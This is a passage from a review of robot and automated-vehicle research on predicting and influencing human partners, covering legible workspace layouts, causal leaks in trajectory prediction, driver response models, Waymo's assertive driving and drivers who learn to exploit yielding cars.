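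Parekh and Losey left SILI out of both experiments, partly because it is designed to keep a partner's strategy constant and these tasks required strategies that kept changing. They also asked people in the block task to choose a pattern, keep to it and avoid picking at random, which made those people more regular than they might otherwise have been.

RILI can detect that a partner has changed rules, but it treats the change as random, so it cannot plan for changes that its own behavior might cause. Sagheb and colleagues show that latent-strategy methods also act as though the partner's hidden strategy will be revealed at the next step, so a robot using them has no reason to probe for it. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) still describe fixed adaptation rules as the usual assumption in this research. Their own planner tracks a driver's strategy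 from moment to moment and, on a slower timescale, whether the driver sees the automated car as assertive or defensive.

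## Arranging a workspace so that human movement is easier to predict

A robot with a stability reward may need hundreds of encounters to learn what keeps its partner steady. Tung and colleagues instead have the robot prepare the workspace before the person starts. As with the two bottles, when two cubes are close together, the robot may not be able to tell until late which one the person is reaching for. It therefore rearranges the cubes and projects virtual barriers through an augmented-reality headset, so that the easiest path to each cube soon looks different from the others. A good layout works without the moves that Ghose and colleagues' robot makes during the task to steer people to critical decision points.

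### Scoring a layout

To score a layout, the method uses the formula that Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa developed for robot motion. An observer sees a hand move from its starting point S to a point Q, and works out how much of a detour this would be on the way to each possible goal G:

detour to G = cost of path so far + lowest cost from Q to G − lowest cost from S to G

P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−detour to G).

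In an invented example, someone reaches for a blue cube that has another cube close to it. Both cubes are 50 cm from the hand. After moving 20 cm, the hand is 30 cm from the blue cube and 31 cm from the other. The detours, meaning the extra distance compared with the shortest route from the start, are 0 and 1 cm, so the probability that the person is reaching for the blue cube is 73 percent. If a thin barrier separates the two routes, a hand on the blue side has to go back around it to reach the other cube, which makes the remaining distance 34 cm. That detour is then 4 cm, and the probability of the blue cube rises to 98 percent, even though the hand has made the same movement.

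If the most probable goal is the correct one, the score is the gap between the two highest probabilities, here 0.46 without the barrier and 0.96 with it. If the most probable goal is wrong, the score is −c times the length of the path so far, where c is a constant. The method then adds these scores over the whole task:

total = Σ over valid task orders, Σ over steps, Σ over possible goals (score for that goal).

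In a valid order, each step comes after its prerequisites. If someone setting a table has to put down the plate before the fork or spoon, the fork and spoon count as possible goals only after the plate is down. So the layout only has to separate goals the person might choose between at the same stage.

### Keeping the best layout of each kind

The number of possible layouts grows exponentially with the number of goals and barriers and the size of the workspace, so the robot can't check them all. It uses a search method called MAP-Elites, which keeps a table of the best layouts found so far, with one cell for each combination of the designer's chosen features. In a cooking game, the features were the number of barriers and the order of the workstations, so one cell might hold the best layout with three barriers and the onions next to the fish.

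The search first generates random layouts and puts each one in the matching cell. It then repeatedly picks a stored layout, tries small changes such as moving a station or removing a barrier, and continues from the best result until the score stops improving. Each new layout is compared only with the one already in its cell, so a mediocre layout with one barrier can be kept alongside better ones with four. A later change may turn it into the best layout.

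Tung and colleagues used the highest-scoring layout in the whole table for their experiments. A designer who wanted fewer barriers could choose a layout from a different cell.

### A cooking game played alone

In the first experiment, 20 online participants played a version of Overcooked, a game in which players fetch ingredients, cook them and deliver the dishes. Each person played alone, which isolated the effect of the layout from that of a partner. After a practice round, they made three soups in each of four kitchens:

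- *random*, the kitchen with the median legibility score out of 1,000 random ones
- *efficient*, designed to minimize walking distance
- *legible*, designed to maximize the legibility score
- *legible-efficient*, designed for both.

The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what people were trying to minimize as they moved, then tested how well the observer could predict each goal from part of a path. They scored the predictions with F1, which penalizes both false alarms and missed goals and equals 1 for perfect prediction. The score was 0.477 in the random kitchen, 0.512 in the efficient one, 0.744 in the legible-efficient one and 0.799 in the legible one.

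Shortening people's walks therefore did little to reveal where they were going. The kitchen designed for both aims achieved about four-fifths of the legible kitchen's improvement over the efficient one, which suggests that a designer may not have to choose between them. But Tung and colleagues do not report how far people walked or how long they took in any of the kitchens, so the study doesn't show how much extra time or effort, if any, the legible layout required. They also tested only one kitchen of each kind.

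The legible kitchen had the best accuracy, or was comparable to the best, at every stage except when the observer had seen 30 percent of the path. Tung and colleagues attribute this dip to the penalty for wrong predictions, which grows with the length of the path seen so far. If the penalty is 1 per step, a layout that causes a mistake after three steps is penalized 3 and one that causes a mistake after seven is penalized 7, so the search favors the first. This explains why the search would accept some early errors, but it doesn't fully explain why the dip came at 30 percent, because a mistake at 10 percent would be penalized even less.

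The search made a similar trade-off between ingredients. The observer always predicted tomatoes and dishes correctly in the legible kitchen but did worse with cabbage. The recipes used cabbage only once, so mistakes about it had little effect on the total score.

### Reaching for cubes beside a robot arm

In the second experiment, 12 people aged 19 to 31 worked with a robot arm to arrange cubes in two columns. The person reached for a cube first, and the robot picked a different one once it was confident enough of the person's choice. Each participant made eight recorded reaches in each of four layouts. In the baseline layout, the researchers sorted the cubes by color and shape. The other layouts rearranged the cubes, added virtual barriers, or did both.

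For each cube, the prediction model learned the hand's average position at each moment of the reach and a covariance matrix describing how much the position varied. The trace of this matrix is the sum of the variances in the two directions across the table. The determinant also accounts for how the hand's positions in the two directions vary together.

| Layout | Average determinant | Average trace | F1 score |
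|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.36 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.12 × 10⁻³ | 0.704 |
| Cubes rearranged | 8.50 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.90 × 10⁻³ | 0.753 |
| Barriers added | 6.14 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.90 × 10⁻³ | 0.796 |
| Both | 1.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.77 × 10⁻³ | 0.936 |

With both changes, the determinant fell by 88 percent and the trace by 61 percent. The drop in the trace means the hand's typical distance from its average path shrank by about 38 percent.

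Low variance and well-separated paths both help the robot predict which cube the hand is moving toward, although the legibility score doesn't reward low variance directly. Suppose the average paths to two cubes are 6 cm apart at some moment, and the hand's position varies around each with a standard deviation of 6 cm. A robot that guesses the closer path will be wrong 31 percent of the time. If the standard deviation falls by 38 percent, the error rate drops to 21 percent. If the paths are also 12 cm apart, it drops to 5 percent.

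When the model had seen less than half of the reach, its predictions were significantly more accurate in the layout with both changes than in the baseline layouts. The model also needed fewer training examples in that layout. The layout's advantage was significant with a third of the training data, and the model reached about 90 percent accuracy with half the data.

These results are good evidence that the layout made this group's reaches easier to predict. They are weaker evidence about new people, because the researchers balanced the training and test sets by goal and do not describe keeping all of each person's reaches in the same set. The model may therefore have trained on other reaches by the people it was tested on. The researchers also do not report whether better predictions helped the team finish sooner.

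### Free to choose the goal, but not every route

The robot updates its prediction at every step, so people can still change their minds midway, but the barriers close off some routes. The barriers are only images, so they work only if people wear the headset and avoid them. Someone who reaches through a barrier takes a path that the layout score did not cover, and the robot may guess wrong.

A workshop paper by Tung, Luebbers and colleagues (2023), *Improving Human Legibility in Collaborative Robot Tasks through Augmented Reality*, proposed asking participants how fluent and safe the collaboration felt and which setup they preferred, and measuring how quickly a mobile robot finished its work in a warehouse. The 2024 paper reports none of these results and leaves open whether complex layouts increase mental load. They might, because sorting cubes by color and shape probably makes them easier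 to find, and the optimized layout can break up that order.

Tung and colleagues also ask whether the barriers would still be needed after several sessions, or whether people would keep using the revealing paths without them. Studies of physical obstacles offer only indirect evidence. In *Impaired Motor Recycling during Action Selection in Parkinson's Disease* (Fritsche, van der Wel and colleagues, 2020), people moved a wooden dowel over an obstacle, then between other targets with no obstacle in the way. They kept lifting it higher than necessary, even after switching hands, but the effect faded over the next three movements, which took about a second each.

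Longer practice might not make the habit last. *Neural correlates of learning and trajectory planning in the posterior parietal cortex* describes two monkeys that learned to reach around obstacles. Their reaches at first showed after-effects when the obstacles were gone, but these gradually disappeared over months of training. If people are similar, they may get better at switching between curved and direct reaches instead of keeping the curved ones. A direct reach also takes less effort, which gives people a reason to go back to it.

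### Protecting the goal that is hardest to recognize

The method could make poor predictions for cabbage in the cooking game because it adds up scores, so success with common goals can outweigh failure with a rare one. Research on *goal recognition design*, which is older, uses the worst case instead. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (Kasumba, Yu and colleagues, 2024) traces this research to work by Sarah Keren and colleagues in 2014. The usual measure is *worst-case distinctiveness*, the largest number of steps someone can take without revealing their goal. If the shortest paths to two shelves share their first four steps, the measure is 4. Blocking a square so that the paths split after one step lowers it to 1.

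Tung, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*, also design for the worst case. Here a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, and the robot takes over once it is confident about the target. For each pair of goals, the method calculates m, the log of the odds in favor of the true goal if the person steers perfectly, and σ, the standard deviation that joystick noise adds to it. The safety margin, or *slack*, is

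slack = m − zσ.

The value of z depends on how often the designer will accept a wrong prediction and how many other goals there are. With a 5 percent limit on wrong predictions and three objects, z is 1.96, so the slack is 1.04 if m is 3 and σ is 1. With eight objects, z rises to 2.45 and the slack falls to 0.55, because the prediction can be wrong in more ways.

The search maximizes the smallest slack among all pairs. If that minimum is above zero, the robot will identify each goal correctly at least 95 percent of the time, provided the method's assumptions hold. These include a known list of goals, a person who doesn't switch between them, and joystick noise that follows a normal distribution.

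In simulations, the optimized layouts gave 100 percent accuracy in all five scenes with two to five objects, compared with 88 to 100 percent for random layouts. In the scene with eight objects, the smallest slack was negative, so the guarantee did not apply. Accuracy there rose from 25 to 54 percent according to the results table, but from 67 to 97 percent according to the text. For a desk with three objects, the robot took longer to recognize the goal in the optimized layout according to the table, but less time according to the text.

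The simulated users steered straight toward their goals, with the kind of noise the method assumes. The researchers also demonstrated the system on real tabletop tasks, including making tea and assistive feeding, but they have not yet run user studies of usability, trust and efficiency.

### Combining layout with robot motion

A robot could also choose its movements and the layout together, which the 2024 paper leaves to future work. *Improving Human-Robot Collaboration via Computational Design* (Zhi and Lien, 2024) combines the two, but it optimizes for saving time and keeping the person and robot out of each other's way, not for predictability. Its method plans paths for both in each candidate kitchen, with the robot adapting to the person. The optimized kitchens reduced completion time by 20 percent and path length by 10 percent compared with random layouts. The legibility study leaves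 out measures like these.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses environments and robot paths together to learn what people want. The robot generates hypothetical surroundings, such as a route over gravel instead of grass, and asks which of two paths the person prefers. Participants reported a lower mental workload than with earlier methods, but they were comparing robot paths, not working among barriers. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) similarly changes rewards so that different types of people behave differently. None of this work tests whether planning the layout and robot motion together makes a person's movements easier to predict.

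### When people don't take the shortest path

The tabletop search assumed that people would take the shortest path around the barriers. Kasumba and colleagues tested a similar assumption by having 200 online workers move through small grids with blocked squares. A shortest-path model predicted 71 percent of moves in the test data, while a neural network trained on other workers' moves predicted 84 percent.

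The researchers then used each model to redesign 30 grids, making up to 20 changes to each, and recruited another 200 workers. In the grids designed with the neural network, people with different goals generally had fewer moves in common. Their goals were also easier to infer, but the inference used the same network, which may have favored those grids.

Kasumba and colleagues warn that better models of people could also make surveillance easier. Their model assumes that people's behavior stays the same, so it can't predict how people might change their routes as they use a redesigned space every day.

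## Whether people respond as the planners assume

Planners that choose a robot's movements depend on assumptions about people, as workspace layouts do. The four main ones are about how a person will respond within a single encounter. The 2016 merging planner relies on all four, and later planners rely on some of them.

| Assumption | Planners that rely on it | What can happen when it is false |
|---|---|---|
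| The person knows what the robot will do next | The merging planner, and the probing and road-capacity methods that reuse its nested optimization | The person reacts later than predicted, or not at all |
| The robot knows the person's reward | The merging planner, the two-level highway planner and most other game-based planners | The robot predicts the wrong maneuver, or the right one with the wrong timing |
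| The person picks the best reply, or usually does | Best reply: the merging planner. Noisily rational: the two-level planner and the probing cars' belief updates | The robot misjudges how often people make costly mistakes |
| The person resembles those the robot learned from | The merging planner, with weights from one driver, and latent-strategy methods that train on simulated partners | Predictions that hold on average fail for an individual |

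Designers can weaken these assumptions one at a time. The long-range half of the two-level planner models the driver as reacting only to the car's current action. Latent-strategy methods such as LILI learn what a partner does without estimating the partner's reward. But Sagheb and colleagues point out that game-based planners generally assume the robot knows the person's reward or can estimate it beforehand.

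The noisily rational model allows for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) compares this model with a risk-aware one, in which people can give some outcomes and probabilities too much weight. The study used drivers' choices at a traffic light that might turn red. Both models predicted the choices when the light often turned red, but the risk-aware model predicted better overall, particularly when drivers chose badly.

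Drivers may also try to influence the car, for example by speeding up to discourage a merge. Most models do not account for this behavior. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink note in *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* that most have one driver respond to the other without trying to change what the other does.

### Seeing a merge and forcing one

A planner can also use a neural network trained on recorded traffic instead of modeling the driver with a reward function. The network receives one car's future path and predicts the paths of the others. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues call this *conditional behavior prediction* in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021), and phrase the problem as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?"

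Recordings of human driving do not fully answer whether people respond as planners assume. They show what happened when a human driver chose to merge, and drivers make that choice partly by watching the people around them. Suppose that in 100 recorded encounters, 50 of the drivers behind start to make room on their own. The other driver merges in 45 of those encounters but in only 2 of the remaining 50. Suppose also that when someone merges although the driver behind has not made room, that driver has a 40 percent chance of braking in time.

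The recordings therefore contain 47 merges, and on average the driver behind yielded in 45.8 of them, or 97.4 percent. If a car merged in all 100 encounters, the 50 drivers who were already making room would yield, and so would 40 percent of the others, for a total of only 70 percent. In the earlier merge example, merging pays only if the driver brakes more than about 97 percent of the time. A planner that uses the 97.4 percent figure calculates that merging is worth 2.3 points and waiting is worth 2, so it merges, but the true value of merging, at the 70 percent rate, is −26.5 points.

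The difference also shows up in the formulas. Let r be the merging car's path and h the other driver's, each a series of steps. If the planner forces the car along r, the probability of h is

P(h | do(r)) = Π P(hₜ | both paths so far),

where Π multiplies over the steps. If an observer only sees that a car followed r, the probability is

P(h | r) ∝ Π P(hₜ | both paths so far) × P(rₜ | both paths so far).

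The extra factor is the probability that a human in the merging car would have made each move, given what the other driver was doing. This probability is higher when the other driver was already making room, so including it raises the predicted chance that the other driver will yield. A car following a fixed plan makes the same moves whatever the other driver does, so its forecast should not include the factor.

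Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, warn that confusing the two probabilities makes a planner too sure that others will yield. In their simulation, a human-driven car and a robot car each start 15 metres from the same collision point, the human car travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5. Priority goes to whichever car would arrive sooner at its current speed, so the human car has it at first. The robot car then accelerates to 10 metres per second regardless of what the human does. If the human car held its speed, it would lose priority after 0.75 seconds, 9 metres from the collision point.

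Tang and colleagues used 10,000 simulated trials to compare the conditional prediction with what happened when the robot car carried out the plan. The prediction was that the human car would always yield and the cars would never collide. In some trials, however, the human car failed to yield, and when it did yield, it started braking much later than predicted. The researchers do not report how often it failed to yield. They also chose the speeds and random variation themselves, so the test shows that the error can be dangerous but not how large it is in ordinary traffic.

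Tang and colleagues then looked for the same error in Trajectron++, a network that predicts six seconds ahead, using recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. Nobody can react to a movement that has not happened yet, so the robot car's path after the first two seconds should not affect predictions for those two seconds. The researchers checked this with Shapley values, which here measure how much each part of the robot car's future path improves accuracy on average. For the average position error over the first two seconds, the path during those seconds contributed 0.0148. The two later parts contributed 0.0049 and 0.0044, together more than 60 percent as much. When the researchers cut a connection that let the whole path affect the early predictions, the later contributions fell to zero.

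The leak had raised the network's score on a measure of the probability it assigned to the true paths. The leaky network scored 13.4 percent better than a version that did not receive the robot car's path, while the repaired one scored only 4.8 percent better. A benchmark based on that measure would rank the leaky network higher, even though it is less suitable for planning. Tang and colleagues could not determine from recordings how often the leak would lead to a dangerous plan. They expect it to matter mainly in highly interactive situations, which are a small share of traffic.

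Cutting the connection does not solve every problem. Recordings contain few unusual maneuvers, so predictions for an unusual plan may be poor. Tang and colleagues suggest adding a detector for such plans. Recordings also omit some signals between drivers. If drivers often merge after the person behind waves them in, but the data omit the wave, even a repaired network will treat the merge as the cause of the yielding.

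More recent papers handle the distinction differently. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) simulates traffic step by step. In one demonstration, the researchers force a car to brake for five seconds while the others follow driving policies learned from recordings, which is much closer to what a planner needs. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its network on a car's actual path over the next five seconds and tests it with the same path, given as one position per second. Those fewer positions still reveal what the car will do later, so the leak remains possible unless the network keeps later positions from affecting earlier predictions.

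### How drivers respond when an oncoming car changes speed

Recordings of human traffic cannot show how people react to an automated car programmed to influence them. Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues tested this more directly in *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles* (2024). Nineteen people in a driving simulator repeatedly turned left across the path of an oncoming automated car that had the right of way. The car appeared 80 metres away, at a speed that would bring it to the intersection in 4.5 or 5.5 seconds.

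The car then held its speed or changed it in one of four ways. In a *nudge*, it slowed down or sped up by 4 metres per second over one second, then returned to its original speed over the next. In the longer maneuvers, it slowed down or sped up for two seconds, changing its speed by 8 metres per second. From 3,800 decisions, the researchers fitted a regression that implies these chances of a typical participant turning before the car arrived:

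| What the oncoming car does | 4.5 seconds away at first | 5.5 seconds away at first |
|---|---|---|
| Long acceleration | 13% | 48% |
| Acceleration nudge | 22% | 64% |
| Constant speed | 25% | 67% |
| Deceleration nudge | 35% | 77% |
| Long deceleration | 60% | 90% |

The deceleration nudge made people more likely to turn (p < 0.001), but the acceleration nudge had no detectable effect (p = 0.35). A car's movements can therefore influence drivers, though far less reliably than a best-reply model implies. Such a model always predicts the same choice in the same situation. For the long deceleration with the shorter gap, either prediction would be wrong at least 40 percent of the time.

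That case is also evidence against the assumption that drivers know the car's plan. With the long deceleration, the car takes about seven seconds to arrive instead of 4.5. At constant speed, one extra second raised the chance of turning from 25 to 67 percent, so a driver who knew about the full delay would almost certainly turn. Many people seem to have decided before seeing much of the slowdown. Those who turned typically started about 0.6 seconds after the car appeared, and the car began slowing only after a quarter of a second. Confusion may also have played a part. Participants could press a button when the car's behavior seemed weird or unintuitive, and they mostly did so when they had waited for a car that was making the long deceleration.

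Zgonnikov and colleagues explain the decisions without a reward. In their model, the driver accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for going or one for waiting. Apart from the noise, the evidence for going changes at the rate

0.55 × (seconds to arrival + 0.005 × metres away − 6.8).

When the car appears, the evidence favors waiting, at about −1.0 with the shorter gap and −0.5 with the longer one. But the modeled driver starts about two-thirds of the way to the threshold for going, and noise often pushes the driver past it within the first second. This fits the finding that people's decisions to go came about a second sooner than their decisions to wait.

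The researchers fitted the model without data from the nudge conditions, and it still predicted the pattern of choices in them. A planner could use it to estimate reactions to other speed changes. However, the researchers fitted it to all the participants together, so they have not shown how well it would predict a new driver. The participants were also similar. All 19 were between 22 and 28, and 16 were men.

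The car followed a script instead of planning its movements. The researchers do not go as far as recommending nudges. A car that slows down and then speeds up seems to yield and then take priority, and earlier studies found that such ambiguous signals can cause problems.

### Testing a reward model on recorded lane changes

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink tested a close copy of the merging planner's reward-based driver model in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021). They extracted 5,581 lane changes to the left from highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways, and used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the driver's reward weights for each one. This failed in 41 percent of cases, usually because the algorithm moved toward weights that would reward the driver for departing from their preferred speed.

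The remaining 3,279 models then drove in the same situations they had been trained on, with the exact future paths of the surrounding vehicles as input. All of the real drivers had changed lanes in these situations, but only 40.2 percent of the models did. Another 26.7 percent hit a vehicle, 18.1 percent stayed in their lane, and 15.0 percent left the road. The models that changed lanes left an average time gap of 0.85 seconds to the vehicle ahead, compared with 1.05 seconds for the real drivers.

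Many of the collisions came from how the model penalizes closeness. The penalty depends on distance alone, so a person who moves into a gap between two cars incurs a high penalty. The algorithm can fit this behavior only by giving closeness a low weight. The modeled driver still has no reason to enter the busier lane, so it stays behind the slower vehicle ahead. The penalty is now too weak to keep it from hitting that vehicle.

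Siebinga and colleagues point out that wrong predictions about human drivers can make an automated car too aggressive or too cautious. If the model wrongly predicts that a driver will stay in the next lane, the car may accelerate just as the driver moves in front of it. If the model wrongly predicts that drivers will accept tiny gaps, the car may leave more room than it needs.

A planner that used this model would probably do better than these figures suggest. The researchers kept a horizon of five steps, so the modeled drivers looked only 0.2 seconds ahead at the recordings' 25 frames per second. Each model also simulated the whole maneuver from its starting point, so errors could build up, whereas a planner starts each new prediction from where the driver actually is. But the test was easier in another way, because each model had to reproduce only the maneuver it had learned from. The researchers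 did not connect the model to an automated car, so they could not say which errors would matter.

### How accurate a response model has to be

No response model will match people exactly, so a designer has to decide which errors to accept. Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, propose judging a model by whether interactions succeed in terms of safety, performance and human satisfaction. A model needs to be most accurate about the behavior that most affects those outcomes. A robot helping someone make tea needed to predict how quickly the person would understand its movements. Modeling the person's arm movements would have made no difference, although a robot handing over dishes did need such a model.

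A planner may rely on a response that people would rather not make, or on one that they cannot make. A driver can brake firmly for a merging car but would rather not, so a planner that relies on firm braking makes the encounter less pleasant. If the driver would have to react faster than any human can, the encounter may end in a crash.

In the merge example, some prediction errors matter much more than others. If a driver will brake 60 percent of the time and the model predicts 90, the car waits anyway and loses nothing. If the true figure is 96 percent and the model predicts 98, the car merges when it should have waited, but loses only 1.2 points on average. It loses 28.5 points if the model predicts 97.4 percent when the true figure is 70, as in the example with recorded merges. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) similarly notes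 that common benchmark accuracy scores treat equally large errors alike, even though an error about a car that is turning away may be harmless and one about a car crossing the robot's path could be catastrophic.

A model can also leave out rare behavior that matters for safety. In Markkula and Dogar's example, an automated car would not be defensive enough if it relied on a model in which the lead driver never reacts late or brakes hard. They suggest that the model may only need to include these rare events with realistic probabilities, without explaining why they happen. Merging is harder to model, because a good model may also need to represent drivers' signals, their lasting goals and their willingness to accommodate one another.

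Benchmark models can have similar problems. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* examines two models meant to represent a competent and careful driver when regulators approve automated cars. One did not seem to meet that standard, and the other seemed too careful.

Designers of influential robots have two main replies to worries about accuracy. One is that a car that replans often can correct its mistakes. Suppose a merging car notices in time nine out of ten times that the driver behind is not braking, and backs out at a cost of 5 points. If p is the probability that the driver does not brake, merging is now worth

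5(1 − p) − p(0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100) = 5 − 19.5p.

This exceeds the 2 points for waiting if p is below about 0.15, so merging is the better choice when the driver brakes more than about 85 percent of the time, rather than 97 percent. Replanning makes a moderately wrong model much less dangerous. But if drivers brake only 70 percent of the time, merging is worth −0.85 points, and a planner that assumes 97.4 percent will keep choosing it. Replanning also helps less when the car has little room to back out or the driver reacts late.

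The other approach is for the robot to learn about each person during the encounter. The probing cars do this, and Sagheb and colleagues recommend keeping a probability distribution over several models of the person and updating it as the person acts. The robot then doesn't have to assume that everyone is alike, but it can choose only among the models it has. In the highway test, the researchers had already fitted the weights to each driver's own lane change, and most of the models still didn't behave as the driver had. Estimating the weights during an encounter will not help much if the reward leaves out what drivers care about. Siebinga and colleagues recommend features based on how drivers judge risk, such as time to collision instead of distance.

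Siebinga and colleagues also accept that an inaccurate model can be "good enough" if the car remains safe despite the errors, but they want designers to decide how much error is acceptable for each planner and test against that limit. Markkula and Dogar suggest *ablation*, which means removing one part of the model at a time to see whether interactions get worse. Fisac and colleagues did something similar when they removed the influence term from their highway planner, and the car did better without it. Ablations with human participants would show which assumptions matter outside simulation. Training a larger network on more recordings would not show this by itself, because high accuracy does not reveal which aspects of behavior the interaction depends on.

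### Assertive robotaxis

Robotaxis now encounter far more drivers and pedestrians than any simulator study has included. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, said the company wanted to make its cars "confidently assertive." He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic, and that cars become disruptive when they are too passive. The article also reports that a Waymo startled a pedestrian by accelerating as soon as he had passed the front of the car.

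David Margines, another Waymo product director, told the San Francisco Chronicle that "being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable," because the car does what other people expect. He is describing a car that people can predict, whereas the planners in the earlier sections try to predict people or make them more predictable. The two may be connected, because the merging planner assumes that the other driver knows its plan, and a driver who can tell what a car will do next comes closer to knowing it. Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco* reports that Waymo had expected some trade-off from the change but did not find one. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reports that the cars became safer, according to Margines and Waymo's data, but notes that its reporters had not seen the data.

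Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. These figures cover all of its driverless driving in five metropolitan areas. They make it unlikely that assertive driving has made the cars more dangerous than human drivers overall, but they do not show how often people yield to an assertive move, how hard those people brake, or whether the cars had fewer crashes before they began driving more assertively.

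The interviews also do not show how the cars choose these moves. An assertive car could be planning around a prediction that others will yield, imitating human drivers, or following rules that make it hesitate less. Waymo's website lists the 2021 paper on conditional behavior prediction among its research, but that does not mean its taxis use the method.

Public roads currently provide little new evidence about highway merges, which many of the planners handle in simulation. In November 2026, California banned Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. As Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the company then suspended interstate driving nationwide, leaving its cars mainly on local roads and minor state highways.

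## How influence fades as people get used to the robot

A response model can fit a driver well at the first merge and badly by the tenth, because the driver has been learning about the car. Most planners that influence people use a *static human model*, which assumes that a person always reacts to the same robot behavior by the same rule. LILI lets a partner's strategy change between encounters, but only by a fixed rule. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when a leader-follower planner interacts with the same people dozens of times.

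### Thirty-six encounters with one planner

The automated car used the nested optimization from the merging planner and treated every encounter as a new game. Ten people took part in person, driving a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. Another 45 took part online, where they watched the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. Each participant met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. They scored points for making progress and lost points for crashing or leaving the road.

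The car's reward at each step was

−(speed of the participant's car) − 10 if the cars collide.

It therefore did best when the participant hardly moved. Its planner modeled participants as caring about the score on their screen, where a crash lost them 100 points, and so predicted that they would brake when it cut in front. At first they often braked. The researchers then compared each person's last encounter in each setting with their first.

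| Setting | Online: how often people passed the car | In person: how far people drove |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | More often (p < 0.001) | Farther (p < 0.05) |
| Intersection | More often (p < 0.001) | Farther (p < 0.05) |
| Roundabout | No significant change (p = 0.248) | Farther (p < 0.001) |

Online participants rarely yielded at the roundabout even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. The car had little influence on them there, so that influence could not fade much.

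The in-person participants had practiced without the automated car until they reached expert-level scores, so better steering probably doesn't explain the change. But no group drove alongside a car that wasn't trying to slow them down, so some of the change may have come from getting more familiar with the game, such as learning how close two cars could get without crashing.

The car's reward also conflicted directly with the goal of the participants, who scored by moving quickly. The experiment shows that people learn to escape influence that works against their interests, but it is much weaker evidence about influence that helps them. In the table-carrying study, everyone who had switched to HERB's way of turning the table in the first part kept using it in the second. An ordinary merge is somewhere in between, since yielding delays the driver for a moment, but the delay is hardly worth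 resisting.

### Learning that a car will give way

A car can also lose influence by accommodating people too much. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, had people on Mechanical Turk play a driving game with a one-lane bridge. In each of 20 rounds, the person's car and an automated car approached the bridge from opposite ends, and the car that started closer had the right of way. The person earned 13 cents minus one cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

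For the 18 people in the control group, the automated car followed the right-of-way rules but backed off the bridge if the person drove onto it anyway. Sixteen of them bullied the car at least once, by forcing it back or by blocking it until time ran out, and all 16 did so again. Only 32 percent of the control group described their own driving as fair, while 91 percent said the car's was.

Another 37 people met a car that retaliated. After a round in which the person bullied it, the car spent the next round carrying out a *Stackelberg punishment*. This is the policy that earns the car the most while keeping the person's reward at or below a cap θ, even if the person makes the best possible reply:

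maximize the car's reward, subject to the person's reward ≤ θ.

Cooper and colleagues set θ at 2 cents, and under the resulting policy the car drove onto the bridge and blocked it for 18 seconds before crossing. If the person then respected the right of way, the car cooperated again in the following round. In the simplified game used to compute the policy, a person seems to have earned about 12 cents by crossing first and 10 by waiting. A person who bullied the car therefore gained about 2 cents and lost 8 or 10 in the next round.

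Of the 31 people in this group who bullied the car, 14 did it only once, compared with none of the 16 in the control group (p = 0.0016). The other 17 either stopped after more than one punishment or never stopped. The car also honked while someone was bullying it and throughout each punishment round, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the horn from that of the delay. During development, people had understood why the car was blocking them only when it honked.

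The punishment would be hard to use on a road. The car would have to recognize the same driver later, and an 18-second blockade would delay everyone else who wanted to cross. Drivers can still exploit a car they have never encountered, because they can apply what they learned from one robotaxi to the rest of the fleet.

There is some evidence that drivers treat automated cars differently. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) had 18 people in a field test in the Netherlands drive near a car that only appeared to drive itself. When these drivers could recognize the car as automated, they accepted smaller gaps and merged closer in front of it after overtaking.

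Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for the same pattern in recordings from Waymo's cars. They compared 706 occasions when a human driver cut in ahead of the Waymo with 3,172 when one cut in ahead of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of the Waymo and 9.57 metres ahead of human drivers. Among cut-ins at similar speeds, the difference was nearly as large, with median gaps of 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

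Exploitation could explain this, but it fits other parts of the data less well. Gaps under five metres were less common ahead of the Waymo (9.1 percent) than ahead of human drivers (14.4 percent). In 91 percent of the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo, it wasn't gaining on the other car when that car crossed into its lane. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers may have correctly judged that it is safer to cut in front of a car that brakes so reliably. The Waymo also leaves more room ahead of it than most people do, which may change who cuts in and where. Each recording lasts about nine seconds, so none shows a driver learning from one encounter to the next. The evidence for such learning is mostly anecdotal. For example, InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* describes a driver who goes first at stop signs because she knows the Waymo will stop.

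### Strategies that change quickly and rules that change slowly

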